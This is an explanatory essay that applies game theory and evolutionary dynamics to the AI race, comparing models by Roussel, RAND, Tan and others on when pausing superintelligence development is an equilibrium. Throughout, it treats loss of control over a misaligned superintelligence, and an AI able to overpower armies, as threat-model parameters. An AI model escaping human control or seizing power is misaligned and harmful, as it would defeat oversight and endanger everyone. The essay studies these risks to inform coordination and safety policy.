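# Are Competitive Races Predetermined? Evolutionary Game Theory, Cooperation and the AI Race

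## The claim that races are inevitable and the terms needed to test it

Several companies, most of them American or Chinese, are competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) in what people call the AI race, and governments on both sides see a lead in AI as national power. The race is heading towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would do all the cognitive work that people do, and then superintelligence, which would do nearly all of it far better than people. Many researchers fear that a developer could lose control of such a system. Testing and safety research reduce the danger but take time, so some researchers have proposed that all developers slow down or pause. The usual reply is that no developer will slow down, because any that did would lose the race.

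That reply is a claim about strategy, so it can be examined with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave game theory its modern form in the 1940s. Biologists later adapted it into evolutionary game theory, which studies how behaviours spread through a population or disappear from it.

### The argument in its proponents' words

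The idea of a moratorium on superintelligence is fairly popular. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert et al., 2026) cites polling in which 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. Most critics argue that a moratorium isn't feasible.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a much-quoted case that an AI race is inevitable in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He thought that a lead of only months in superintelligence might decide the military balance, even against a state with nuclear weapons. Governments that took AI seriously enough to fear it would also see the danger of coming second, so he found the hope of a safety treaty "fanciful". In a tight race any arms control would be "extremely unstable", because a signatory could secretly start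 a crash programme and gain a decisive lead. He contrasted this with the nuclear agreements of the 1980s, which left the United States and the Soviet Union with thousands of warheads each, so a cheat who built some more gained little. He expected an AI treaty to be more like an agreement to hold no warheads at all, under which a cheat would gain a great deal.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, took a similar view in January 2026. In *The Adolescence of Technology* he called the idea of stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argued that if one company held back, others would build the same thing nearly as fast. If every company in the democracies held back, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going", and he saw no meaningful way to enforce a halt on them. The writer Hunter Ash, quoted in the essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's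 Dilemma* (2026), argues that building AGI and using it as a weapon are one act. A state can own nuclear weapons without firing them, and its ability to retaliate deters an attack. With AGI, on Ash's account, a state that honours a treaty while its rival builds in secret has no means of retaliating.

As a series of premises, the argument looks like this:

1. Each side gains by racing, whatever the other side does.
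2. No agreement can change that.
3. Racing lowers safety.
4. Lower safety brings disaster.

Opponents of a moratorium need only the claims about incentives and agreements. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, relied on them in September 2026 when he told reporters that with a moratorium "we will lose our edge to China" (Reuters, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*, 2026). He also said that companies should slow down if they wanted to, which is hard to reconcile with the view that no company can risk slowing down. People who fear the outcome accept all four premises and come closer to despair. Joe Benton, a former member of an Anthropic safety team, wrote that many safety researchers feel their companies are "trapped in a race to build superintelligence" (ABC News, *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety*, 2026).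 If such a company stops, less conscientious people take its place, but if it continues, its staff may take part in enormous harm.

### Races and unsafe outcomes

Payoff calculations cannot establish the premises about safety and disaster, which concern engineering and management. A race is a competition to arrive first. Competitors can respond by racing, which means developing at full speed and compromising safety, or by pacing, which means developing only as fast as safety work can keep up. Rivals can in principle pace and still compete, much as airlines compete for passengers under safety rules that all of them must follow.

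There are decent reasons to think that developing AI at full speed reduces safety. The economist David Tan, in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), uses the term "alignment tax" for the time a developer loses by checking that a system's behaviour matches human goals. A developer who fears coming second has a motive to skip these checks. How much safety suffers seems to depend on how close the race is. Aschenbrenner wrote that a country with a two-month lead would have "no margin at all for safety", while one with a two-year lead could spend, say, six extra months on safety work at a critical moment. So he did not regard disaster as inevitable. He wanted the democracies to win by a wide margin and then offer China a deal.

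Competition might even encourage safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei describes Anthropic's strategy as an attempt to start a "race to the top" in which companies compete on safety, although he grants that commercial incentives can also spur a race to the bottom.

Lower safety makes disaster more likely, but not certain. Roussel and colleagues assign racing a 15% chance of catastrophe in their model, based on surveys of AI researchers. Taking that risk would be reckless, even though catastrophe would usually not follow. The probability can also change. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects the idea that AI development is a throw of "grim cosmic dice" and argues that the danger depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can inspect it and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong.

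One can therefore accept that there is a race and still reject the conclusion. In the University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026), Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du call the contest a prisoner's dilemma, the game that theorists most often use for self-defeating competition. Yet they think Washington and Beijing could cooperate on a narrow problem, such as containing cyber incidents caused by AI systems, without trusting each other or slowing down. Conversely, a single developer with no rival could still be careless.

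### Payoffs, equilibrium and dominance

Game theory applies to the premises about incentives and agreements. A game consists of players, the choices open to each, and a payoff for each player at every combination of choices. The payoff is a number that represents how much the player wants that outcome, for whatever reason, so it can reflect money, security, prestige or concern for other people. A payoff table lists these numbers.

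A Nash equilibrium, or equilibrium for short, is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own choice. Roussel and colleagues illustrate it with two friends and two coffee shops. Each friend has a favourite shop, but both care more about being together. If they are both at the same shop, neither wants to leave alone, so the game has two equilibria, one at each shop. The payoffs do not determine which shop the friends will choose. An equilibrium also need not be good for any of the players.

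A dominant strategy is a choice that gives a player the highest payoff whatever the other player does. A player who has one can ignore the other's plans, promises and character. The claim that each side gains by racing, whatever the other does, means that racing is a dominant strategy.

Most of the games that matter here have two players, who each choose to cooperate or defect. In an AI race, cooperating means holding back and defecting means racing. If both players cooperate, each gets the payoff R, for reward. If both defect, each gets P, for punishment. If only one defects, the defector gets T, for temptation, and the cooperator gets S, the "sucker's payoff". The order of these four payoffs, from highest to lowest, determines the kind of game.

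The essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* gives payoffs for two nuclear examples. In the first, two states decide whether to build the bomb. Building lowers a state's payoff by 1, but a state that alone has the bomb can take 2 from its rival, for a net gain of 1. If both build, they end up in a standoff and each loses 1. In the second, both states already have nuclear weapons and decide whether to strike. A state that is attacked can retaliate, but less strongly, because the attack destroys part of its arsenal. The payoffs are symmetric, so the table shows only one state's.

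| This state's choice | Building: rival abstains | Building: rival builds | Striking: rival holds fire | Striking: rival strikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate (abstain or hold fire) | 0 (R) | −2 (S) | 0 (R) | −5 (S) |
| Defect (build or strike) | 1 (T) | −1 (P) | −2 (T) | −4 (P) |

A state finds its best reply by comparing the two numbers in a column. In the building game, the bottom number is higher in both columns (1 against 0, and −1 against −2). Building is therefore dominant, so both states build and each gets −1, when each would have got 0 if neither had built. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game with the order T > R > P > S. Its only equilibrium is mutual defection, though both players prefer mutual cooperation.

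In the striking game, a state's best reply depends on what its rival does. If the rival holds fire, holding fire yields 0 and striking yields −2. If the rival strikes, striking yields −4 and holding fire yields −5. Each state does best to match the other, so there are two equilibria, peace and war, and both states prefer peace. The payoff order is R > T > P > S, which makes the game a stag hunt, also called an assurance game or trust dilemma. The name comes from Rousseau's story of hunters who can bring down a stag together but may each run off after a hare. Players in a stag hunt may fail to cooperate because they lack confidence in each other.

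In chicken, the payoff order is T > R > S > P. Two drivers head for each other, and the worst result for both is that neither swerves. Each wants to do the opposite of what the other does, so in the two equilibria where neither driver chooses at random, one swerves and the other drives on. An AI race would have this form if two reckless programmes were so much more dangerous than one that a state with a reckless rival would rather come second than be reckless too.

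Harmony has no such tension because cooperation is dominant (R > T > S > P or R > S > T > P). The nuclear standoff would become a harmony game if retaliation were perfectly secure, since a first strike would then achieve nothing. In deadlock (T > P > R > S), defection is dominant and both players prefer mutual defection to mutual cooperation. A government that expects large benefits from AI and hardly any danger may well see the race this way. It then faces no dilemma and has no reason to want a treaty.

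Two rivals can also have different payoff structures, for instance when one is far ahead. Which game describes the AI race depends largely on how likely and how bad the players think a loss of control would be.

### Three meanings of "inevitable"

With these terms it becomes easier to see that "inevitable" covers three separate claims.

The claim that races are inevitable can mean that racing is the only equilibrium, as it is in the prisoner's dilemma and in deadlock. People usually mean this when they say that the incentives leave everyone no choice but to race.

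The claim that a race is inevitable can also mean that racing is one equilibrium and restraint is another. Two states in a stag hunt may race for decades because each correctly expects the other to race and neither can do better by stopping alone. To them, this looks much like a prisoner's dilemma. But credible assurance of the other's restraint would be enough to end the race in a stag hunt, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma it would give each state an opportunity to exploit that restraint. Proponents of inevitability often blend the two games. Aschenbrenner argues that a treaty would fail because each state has its own incentive to break out and also fears that a rival will do so first. If breaking out is a state's best choice whatever its rival does, the fear adds nothing, because the state would race anyway. If the state would break out only because of the fear, the game is closer to a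 stag hunt, and credible assurance could be the remedy.

The remaining claim is that nobody can change the payoffs and rules themselves. This is much stronger than a claim about equilibrium, since an equilibrium belongs to a particular game and people sometimes replace the game. Tan argues that racing is the only rational choice once a race to AGI is under way, and in the same paper recommends making developers legally liable and sharing the winner's prize, both of which would alter the payoffs. Dave Karpf goes further in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), writing that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable" because regulation rewards some uses of a technology and punishes others. Amodei was less hopeful in January, when he observed that AI is "such a glittering prize" that even simple measures struggle to pass. By September, however, he was calling for a slower pace and asking democratic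 governments to seek coordination with authoritarian ones. His proposal is far from an agreement, but it implies that he thinks the rules can be changed.

Believing that a race is inevitable may affect whether it happens. In the Center for Humane Technology's *The World That Game Theory Built*, the political theorist Sonja Amadae treats "there is no alternative" as a self-fulfilling assumption. She is right about a stag hunt, where expecting the other player to defect is a good reason to defect. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the belief doesn't change the result, though it may discourage people from trying to change the rules.

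An outcome is fully predetermined if the players reach it from every starting point, regardless of what they expect of one another or which feasible rules they adopt. It is contingent if it depends on payoffs, starting points, chance, expectations or rules that could have been different. Anyone who claims that unsafe AI is predetermined would have to show that racing is the only equilibrium, that no feasible rule would change this, and that racing leads to disaster.

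### Games without rational players

The players described so far know the payoffs, think about what the other side will do and choose accordingly. Real companies and governments do this imperfectly at best, and animals and bacteria do not do it at all. In the early 1970s the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price wanted to explain why animals of the same species so often settle fights without serious injury. They used the same kind of payoff table without assuming that the players reason about their choices.

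Evolutionary game theory starts from a population in which each member follows some strategy by instinct, habit or imitation. Members meet, collect payoffs, and the strategies that do well become more common. In biology the payoff is the number of surviving offspring. Among firms it might be revenue or investment, and strategies spread because successful firms grow and others copy them. (Some writers apply the same reasoning to AI systems themselves.)

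The standard rule for the change is the replicator dynamics, under which a strategy's share of the population grows when it earns more than the average. If x is the share, f the strategy's average payoff and F the population's average, then x changes at the rate x(f − F). For example, a large population of states might meet at random in pairs and play the building game from the table, with half of them abstaining and half building. The abstainers earn 0 or −2 with equal chance, so −1 on average. The builders earn 1 or −1, so 0 on average. The population average is −0.5, so the builders' share grows. Without any state planning this or needing to understand it, the share keeps growing until practically every state builds and earns −1, which is less than the average at the start.

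The counterpart of equilibrium is the evolutionarily stable strategy, a strategy that, once common, no rare alternative can displace. Let E(a, b) be the payoff of strategy a against strategy b. Then s is evolutionarily stable if, for every alternative t, either E(s, s) is greater than E(t, s), or the two are equal and E(s, t) is greater than E(t, t). While t is rare, its players meet s nearly all the time, so t fails if it does worse against s than s does against itself. If both do equally well against s, t still fails if it does worse than s in the rare meetings with t.

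A classical game theorist who argues that races are inevitable has to show that racing serves each player's interests, while an evolutionary theorist needs only to show that those who race grow faster or attract more imitators. If they do, the good intentions of any particular company matter little. The two approaches can also treat danger differently. A player who calculates can weigh a disaster that has never happened, but imitators respond to results they have already seen. A population of firms that copies its fastest growers may therefore learn about a rare disaster only when one occurs.

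## How payoffs decide what kind of game a race is

Two states that are racing could be in either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026) notes that people can play as much chess as they like without being in a chess tournament. Similarly, the fact that many people are building AI very fast doesn't show that going fast is in each one's selfish interest. To find out whether it is, one has to write down the payoffs.

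### A two-player AI race

The game in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* needs only three quantities. W is the value of winning safely, D is the size of the loss if the winner loses control of its AI, and q is the chance that this happens. Each of two sides either builds superintelligence or pauses. If neither builds, nothing changes and both get 0. If one side builds, it is sure to get there first. With probability 1 − q it keeps control and takes W from the loser, and with probability q both sides lose D. If both build, each has an even chance of winning, so the possible gain and loss of W cancel out and only the danger remains. The first superintelligence can defeat or prevent any later one, so only the winner's control over its system matters. The four payoffs are:

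- R = 0
- T = (1 − q)W − qD
- S = −(1 − q)W − qD
- P = −qD

For any q between 0 and 1, T > P > S and R > P. The type of game therefore depends on whether T > R, meaning that building gives a higher payoff than pausing when the rival has paused. This is true if (1 − q)W > qD, or equivalently if q < W/(W + D). The game is a prisoner's dilemma below that threshold and a stag hunt above it.

If disaster is exactly as bad as winning is good (D = W), the threshold is 50%. If disaster is nine times as bad (D = 9W), the threshold is 10%, and at 99 times it is 1%. With W = 10 and D = 90, the payoffs are:

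| Chance of losing control (q) | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 0 | −4.5 | −14 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 10% | 0 | 0 | −9 | −18 | Borderline |
| 20% | −10 | 0 | −18 | −26 | Stag hunt |

At 5%, a side whose rival pauses gains 5 by building. At 20%, it would lose 10 by building, so it has no reason to break an agreement it trusts its rival to keep. But if the rival builds, it loses 26 by pausing and 18 by building, so it builds too.

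Hunter Ash wrote that deterrence could work only if the chance of doom were "well north of 50%". On these payoffs, that is true only for someone who thinks disaster would be at most as bad as winning would be good. Ash also stressed how terrible it would be to come second, but the payoff for coming second does not affect the comparison between T and R. A terrible second place makes a state more afraid of being deceived, but gives it no reason to build when its rival has really paused. The odds of winning a two-sided race do not affect the threshold either. At low values of q, though, a clear favourite may prefer a race to a mutual pause, which makes the game a deadlock for that side.

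A weaker point is the assumption that q is the same however many sides are building. Aschenbrenner expected a country with a long lead to use part of it to work on safety. Suppose a side building alone runs a 5% risk, while two sides in a close race run a 20% risk. With W = 10 and D = 90, a side gains 5 by building against a paused rival, but if the rival builds, it loses 14 by pausing and 18 by joining in. The game is then chicken, so mutual restraint is not an equilibrium. A defender of the stag hunt can reply that a state breaking a treaty would have to build secretly and hurriedly, before its rival found out, so it would hardly be as careful as a developer with a comfortable lead. That seems right for a small lead, but it is less convincing if a state could hide a programme for years.

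### Leads, prizes and uncertainty

Roussel and colleagues drop the assumption that the two sides are equal and model a race between a frontrunner and a laggard. The model has four variables: the capability gap between them, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control, and the uncertainty about whether and how superintelligence can be built. A safe win is worth 1. The winner's advantage runs from 0, where the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, where the loser gets nothing. A pausing state puts safety first but may still reach superintelligence before its rival. A racing state is faster but accepts the 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins. One of the surveys behind that figure covered more than 2,700 researchers, of whom 38% to 51% saw at least a 10% chance of disasters on this scale.

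The paper's formulas are easiest to follow when two equal states compete for a winner-takes-all prize with low uncertainty. If one state pauses, the other can raise its chance of winning from 50% to 82% by racing. This is worth the danger unless a catastrophe would be at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. If one state races, the other still has an 18% chance of winning if it pauses, but pausing is its best choice only if a catastrophe would be more than about 8.9 times as bad as a safe win is good.

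Below 1.6, both states race whatever they expect of each other, which Roussel and colleagues call preemption. Between 1.6 and 8.9, the race is a stag hunt, in which each state does best by matching the other. The researchers call this the world of trust. Above 8.9, both states pause whatever they expect of each other, which the researchers call safe harmony.

The remaining world, subversion, arises only when the states are unequal. Suppose the frontrunner would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice. Once the harm from a catastrophe exceeds about 1.4, the frontrunner pauses whatever the laggard does, because it will probably win anyway. The laggard can raise its chance of winning from 12% to 38% by racing against a paused frontrunner, which is worth the danger until the harm reaches about 3.6. Subversion occurs between those two values, where the frontrunner pauses and the laggard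 races.

The same arithmetic explains why both states have more reason to race when they are nearly level. By racing against a paused rival, a state at parity raises its chance of winning by 32 percentage points, while a frontrunner that already has an 88% chance gains only nine. Each point is worth more when the winner's advantage is large. If the loser keeps 30% of the prize, the thresholds at parity fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 5.9. Doubling the uncertainty in the winner-takes-all case instead lowers them to about 0.8 and 2.2, because extra speed then has less effect on who wins.

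The size of the prize depends on whether winning brings supremacy. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that the winner could completely dominate the losers. If they are right, the prize is smaller and restraint is easier. In the game with W and D, halving W from 10 to 5 while D stays at 90 lowers the threshold from 10% to about 5%.

Roussel and colleagues do not think the conditions for a moratorium are clearly met. They write that the room for one "currently appears limited", though they expect it to grow as people come to see loss of control as worse. As evidence they cite the 2023 open letter for a six-month pause, which gathered over 30,000 signatures, the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks, and the new government safety institutes. These show that officials have heard about the danger, but they are much weaker evidence that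 governments fear it more than losing the race, since governments give up little by signing a declaration.

### Why models of the same race disagree

The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, has published two models of a race between states. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two identical countries that choose once, simultaneously, between baseline and accelerated development. Exactly one country will build AGI and get a payoff of A, while the other gets B. A country on the baseline path has a chance x, below one half, of beating an accelerating rival. If either country accelerates, both face an expected harm c from misuse, loss of control or conflict.

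A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x, which is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B). If this gain exceeds the expected cost, c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is larger, the game is what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, with the payoffs of a stag hunt. With A = 100, B = 40 and x = 0.3, for example, the gain is 12, so the game changes when c passes 12.

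In a second version, AGI may arrive in any round, and until it does the countries earn returns from lesser AI. Restraint is easier if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round and if mutual caution earns more in the meantime than accelerating alone. The second condition looks doubtful in an industry where the faster developer tends to win customers and investors.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) reaches a gloomier result for the United States and China. In Root's model, which allows sabotage, mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium in a single round, although mutual cooperation would give the highest economic growth. Adding "wonder weapons", repeated play and pre-emptive strikes makes the rivalry worse. Cooperation becomes possible when the model includes existential dangers that accumulate over time, such as misuse and misalignment.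 Like Abraham and colleagues, Root therefore finds that a large enough shared danger can change the incentives.

Tan denies this for a race that has already begun. If the rival is about to deploy AGI, a developer can lead or follow. Suppose deployment costs k and the loser gets nothing. In the notation of the two-player game, leading is worth (1 − q)W − qD − k and following is worth −qD. Both include the expected loss qD, so leading is better whenever (1 − q)W > k. With q = 20%, k = 1 and D = 100, a developer will deploy for any prize above 1.25. But deploying is better than nobody deploying only if the prize is above 26.25. Tan calls the range between the two figures the "suicide region". It grows with D, because a worse disaster raises only the second figure.

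The same cancellation occurs in the game that supports a stag hunt. If the rival builds, a side gains P − S = (1 − q)W by building too, so D drops out. D stays in the comparison if the rival pauses. Apart from the cost of deployment, Tan's condition for a prize that justifies the danger is the same as the condition for T > R. The suicide region is thus largely the region in which the other model produces a stag hunt. Tan explains that the two differ because Abraham and colleagues consider players who can still choose whether to race, while Tan takes the opponent's acceleration as given. Tan's result shows that fear of disaster will not make one racer stop alone, but not that two would refuse to stop together.

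The cancellation also holds only if one racer is as dangerous as two. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a pausing state sometimes wins and then avoids catastrophe, so one state's pause reduces the total risk from 15% to about 12%. If a catastrophe would be bad enough, this small reduction makes pausing alone worthwhile.

Even among models that allow mutual restraint, the threshold varies a good deal. Every row of the table uses a 15% risk from racing. For Abraham and colleagues, the table also uses x = 18%, the chance that a pausing state has in the model by Roussel and colleagues. The last column gives the loss from disaster at which mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium. This loss is expressed as a multiple of what the winner gains over the loser or, in the first row, over a mutual pause.

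| Model | If both hold back | Chance of winning by racing alone | Loss needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* | Nobody builds | 100% | 5.7 |
| Abraham and colleagues | One side builds, with less risk | 82% | 2.1 |
| Roussel and colleagues | One side builds safely | 82% | 1.6 |
| Tan | Not an option | Not applicable | No loss is large enough |

The figure in the first row is much higher than in the next two because a side that builds alone goes from no chance of winning to certain victory. In the other two models, each side has a 50% chance when both hold back, so it gains less by cheating. An agreement to develop AI carefully may therefore be easier to sustain than an agreement not to develop it, at least if careful development removes most of the danger.

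### Disputed values and beliefs

The thresholds are only as reliable as the payoff values used to calculate them. A commenter on *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* objected that the benefit of winning might exceed the harm from a disaster, because the winner could shape the whole future according to its own values. If W is twice D, building is the dominant choice until the risk reaches 67%. The commenter added that a leader might hope to escape ageing and death through superintelligence, which would make even a fairly short delay a large loss.

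The essayist answered that government decision-makers, at least, are not taking life extension into account, though company heads may be. Another reply is that someone who counts the whole future as the prize should also count it as lost in a disaster, and that a pause ending in safe development keeps much of that future possible. This reply doesn't address a leader who mainly wants to be alive to see it. An essay in TIME (2023) observed that most people have little at stake in whether Meta beats Microsoft, while researchers and investors seeking fame and fortune may care a great deal. The same race can therefore be a stag hunt for two populations and a prisoner's dilemma for the people who decide on their behalf.

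A pause is also harder to sustain when the two sides estimate q differently, because it holds only if the less worried side would keep it. Suppose that D = 9W, the United States puts the risk at 15% and China puts it at 5%. The United States would keep a pause if China did, but China would build either way. The United States therefore builds too, and the only equilibrium is a race.

Worse, each side may trust its own engineers more than its rival's. Let W = 10 and D = 90 again, and suppose each side puts its own risk of losing control at 8% and its rival's at 20%. Each then expects to gain 2 by building while the other pauses, even though it considers the other's programme far too dangerous. If the rival is racing, Tan's formula adds a "saviour premium" of D times the difference between the two risks, here 10.8, to an expected prize of 9.2. This premium grows with D, so the worse a developer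 thinks a disaster would be, the more it expects to gain by beating a racing rival.

Beliefs can change. The heads of several leading American AI companies have publicly acknowledged the danger, and *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* notes that Xi Jinping has mentioned loss of control in a speech. Shared research on accidents and control might bring the two governments' estimates of the risk closer. But this would help only if they agreed that the risk was high enough, because a shared belief that AI is fairly safe would favour racing.

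### The trust dilemma

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the case for racing itself implies a large risk. It grants advocates of a race two assumptions: the first state with superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and states put their own survival first. A nuclear power that expects its deterrent to become useless then has a reason to attack its rival's data centres before the project is finished. An AI able to overpower every army would also be the worst possible system to lose control of, and a lead that large would probably require capabilities to grow too fast for safety methods to keep up. Even if the AI stayed under control, the few people in charge of it could overpower their own country's institutions. A decisive advantage would therefore raise D and q as well as W.

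From this, Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, or stag hunt. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table swaps the 2 and the 0 if read in the usual order, but the text makes the intended game clear.) They assume these numbers and take no position on how likely loss of control is. Their argument works best against someone who expects superintelligence to decide the military balance but to be easy to control. The danger to democracy may matter less to the people who would hold the power.

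A stag hunt still has a racing equilibrium, and racing can look reasonable, as in an example from Katzke and Futerman. The United States is close to building superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers as bad as losing control, so it builds. To change that decision, a treaty would have to lower the US estimate of the chance that China builds to below 10%.

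Katzke and Futerman's remedy is verification, through inspections or monitoring that would reveal a breach. This leaves the payoffs unchanged but gives each side a reason to expect restraint. They draw on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who found that arms control is rare mainly because monitoring must reveal enough to prove compliance without exposing a state's other military secrets. Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could check a superintelligence project without seeing much else, because it would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI and largely separate from the economy. They concede that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed. Superintelligence projects are hard to distinguish from civilian AI when companies pursue superintelligence by improving the same models they sell to the public. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* also treats verification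 and assurance as the hard part.

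## Starting points, chance and expectations

In a stag hunt, everyone racing and everyone pausing are both equilibria. Which one the players reach depends on the payoffs, how many players are already pausing, luck, and what each player expects of the others.

### The tipping share

Suppose the members of a large population meet at random in pairs, and a share x of them cooperates. A cooperator earns R with probability x and S otherwise. A defector earns T with probability x and P otherwise. With only two strategies, cooperators earn more than the population's average exactly when they earn more than defectors, and the replicator equation becomes:

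dx/dt = x(1 − x)[x(R − T) − (1 − x)(P − S)]

The sign of the square bracket determines whether x rises or falls. R − T is what a player loses by defecting on a cooperator, and P − S is what it loses by cooperating with a defector. In a stag hunt both are positive, so the bracket is negative when cooperators are rare and positive when they are common. It is zero at the tipping share:

x* = (P − S) / [(R − T) + (P − S)]

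Cooperation dies out below x* and takes over above it. A population exactly at x* would stay there, but the slightest disturbance would push it toward one of these outcomes.

In the two-player AI game, P − S is (1 − q)W and R − T is qD − (1 − q)W. They add up to qD, so x* = (1 − q)W/(qD). With W = 10 and D = 90, as before, the values are:

| Chance of losing control (q) | Loss from racing against a pauser (R − T) | Loss from pausing against a racer (P − S) | Tipping share (x*) |
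|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 9 | 100% |
| 15% | 5 | 8.5 | 63% |
| 20% | 10 | 8 | 44% |
| 25% | 15 | 7.5 | 33% |
| 30% | 20 | 7 | 26% |

At 15%, mutual pausing is an equilibrium, but pausing spreads only if about 63% of the population already pauses. If half the population pauses, pausers earn −11 on average and racers −9.25, so pausing disappears. At 20%, with the same even split, pausers earn −13 and racers −14, so pausing spreads to everyone.

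Leading by example fails when nearly everyone is racing. A player that pauses alone earns less than its neighbours, so nobody copies it, even though all of them would be better off pausing together. A group large enough to pass the tipping share could change the outcome by pausing at the same time.

In a prisoner's dilemma R − T is negative, so the bracket is negative at every share and, as long as the payoffs don't change, racing takes over from any starting point. Chicken has no tipping share either, because each strategy does well when it is rare and the population settles at a mixture. In the earlier example, where a lone builder ran a 5% risk and two close competitors ran 20%, about 44% of the population would end up pausing, whatever share paused at the start.

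### Risk dominance

An equilibrium choice is risk-dominant if it has the higher expected payoff when the other player is equally likely to choose either action. In a stag hunt, cooperation is risk-dominant when x* is below one half. In the AI game, pausing is risk-dominant when q > 2W/(2W + D). If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, pausing becomes an equilibrium at q = 10% and risk-dominant at q = 2/11, or about 18%.

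Between those two figures, both sides prefer a joint pause, and neither would break one that it trusted the other to keep. But a side with no idea what its rival would do should race.

### Chance

The replicator equation does not include chance. Bladon, Galla and McKane (2010), in *Evolutionary dynamics, intrinsic noise and cycles of co-operation*, explain that such equations are exact only for infinitely large populations. In a finite population, a few chance events can move the share of cooperators across the tipping point. If nobody ever tries a new strategy, a finite population always ends with everyone using the same strategy, but that strategy can differ from run to run.

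Ten developers play the AI game with q = 20%, W = 1 and D = 9. At each step, a randomly chosen developer compares its average payoff with another's and copies the other's strategy with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the other's payoff minus its own. The tipping point lies between five and six pausers because no developer plays against itself, which matters in a group this small. If six pause at the start, pausing wins about 61% of runs and racing wins the rest, whereas under the replicator equation pausing would always win. If only four pause at the start, pausing still wins about 26% of runs. The same starting point can therefore lead to either outcome, which someone who saw only one run could easily miss.

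A strategy's fixation probability is the chance that it eventually takes over the whole population after a single newcomer adopts it. If strategies made no difference to success, each of N members would have a 1/N chance of being the one everybody ends up copying, so a strategy does better than chance if its fixation probability is above 1/N. Among the ten developers, a lone pauser has a 1.6% chance of converting nine racers, and a lone racer has a 3.5% chance of converting nine pausers. Both are well below the 10% expected by chance, so whichever behaviour is established first is hard to displace.

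If developers also, on rare occasions, try the other strategy at random, neither outcome is permanent. The population moves back and forth, and in this example spends about 31% of its time pausing and 69% racing. *Evolutionary game theory* (Han, 2023) describes the same method applied to a population of 100 AI development teams. Long-run averages are less reassuring for superintelligence, because a population that loses control may not get another chance.

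### The one-third rule

In *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations*, Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues (2004) found that a lone cooperator in a stag hunt has a fixation probability above 1/N, the value expected by chance, if the tipping share is below one third. This rule assumes a large population and weak selection, meaning that payoffs only slightly affect who copies whom.

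The one-third figure comes from how small payoff advantages add up as cooperators take over a population of N. Under weak selection, the payoff difference between cooperators and defectors when i members cooperate is counted N − i times, so the early stages, when cooperators are few, count most. With these weights, the average share of cooperators in a large population is one third. The test is therefore whether cooperators earn more than defectors when they make up a third of the population.

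With D = 9W, the tipping share falls below one third when q passes 25%, and a lone pauser among racers is then more likely to take over than it would be by luck alone. By the same rule, a lone racer among pausers does better than luck only if q is below about 14%. Between 14% and 25%, selection works against a lone newcomer of either kind. Even above 25%, a lone pauser in a population of 100 may have only slightly more than a 1% chance of taking over.

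The rule doesn't depend much on the details of copying. *Universality of weak selection* (2010) reports that mathematicians have derived it for a very wide class of processes. Its other assumptions matter more. According to *Evolutionary Multiplayer Games* (2014), the criterion for infinite populations applies again under strong selection, so a lone cooperator in a stag hunt is at a disadvantage. With more than two players per game, the condition no longer depends simply on the tipping share. *Effects of population growth on the success of invading mutants* (2016) describes simulations in which population growth can make the rule fail.

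These results fit AI companies poorly because a handful of developers is not a large imitating population. According to a working paper from the Hoover Institution (2026), around five companies are in the race, perhaps only two and at most a dozen, and two superpowers are in a second race. For a population of N, the one-third rule becomes x* < (N − 2)/(3N). With five developers, the tipping share must be below one fifth, which requires a risk of about 36% if D = 9W. With two developers, no risk is high enough, because a lone pauser always faces a racer.

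A more basic problem with imitation is that imitators cannot see the expected loss qD, which is part of the formula for x*, until a disaster happens. If they leave that loss out when comparing payoffs, racing against a pauser looks profitable and the tipping share disappears. Imitators then behave as if they were in a prisoner's dilemma, even when the true payoffs make the game a stag hunt.

### Beliefs about the rival

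The same threshold, x*, applies to two governments that calculate rather than imitate. Let p be the probability that a government assigns to its rival pausing. Its expected payoff is pR + (1 − p)S from pausing and pT + (1 − p)P from racing. These are the population averages with p in place of x, so a government should pause only if p is greater than x*. With D = 9W, it needs to be more than 63% confident that its rival will pause if the risk is 15%, and more than 26% confident if the risk is 30%.

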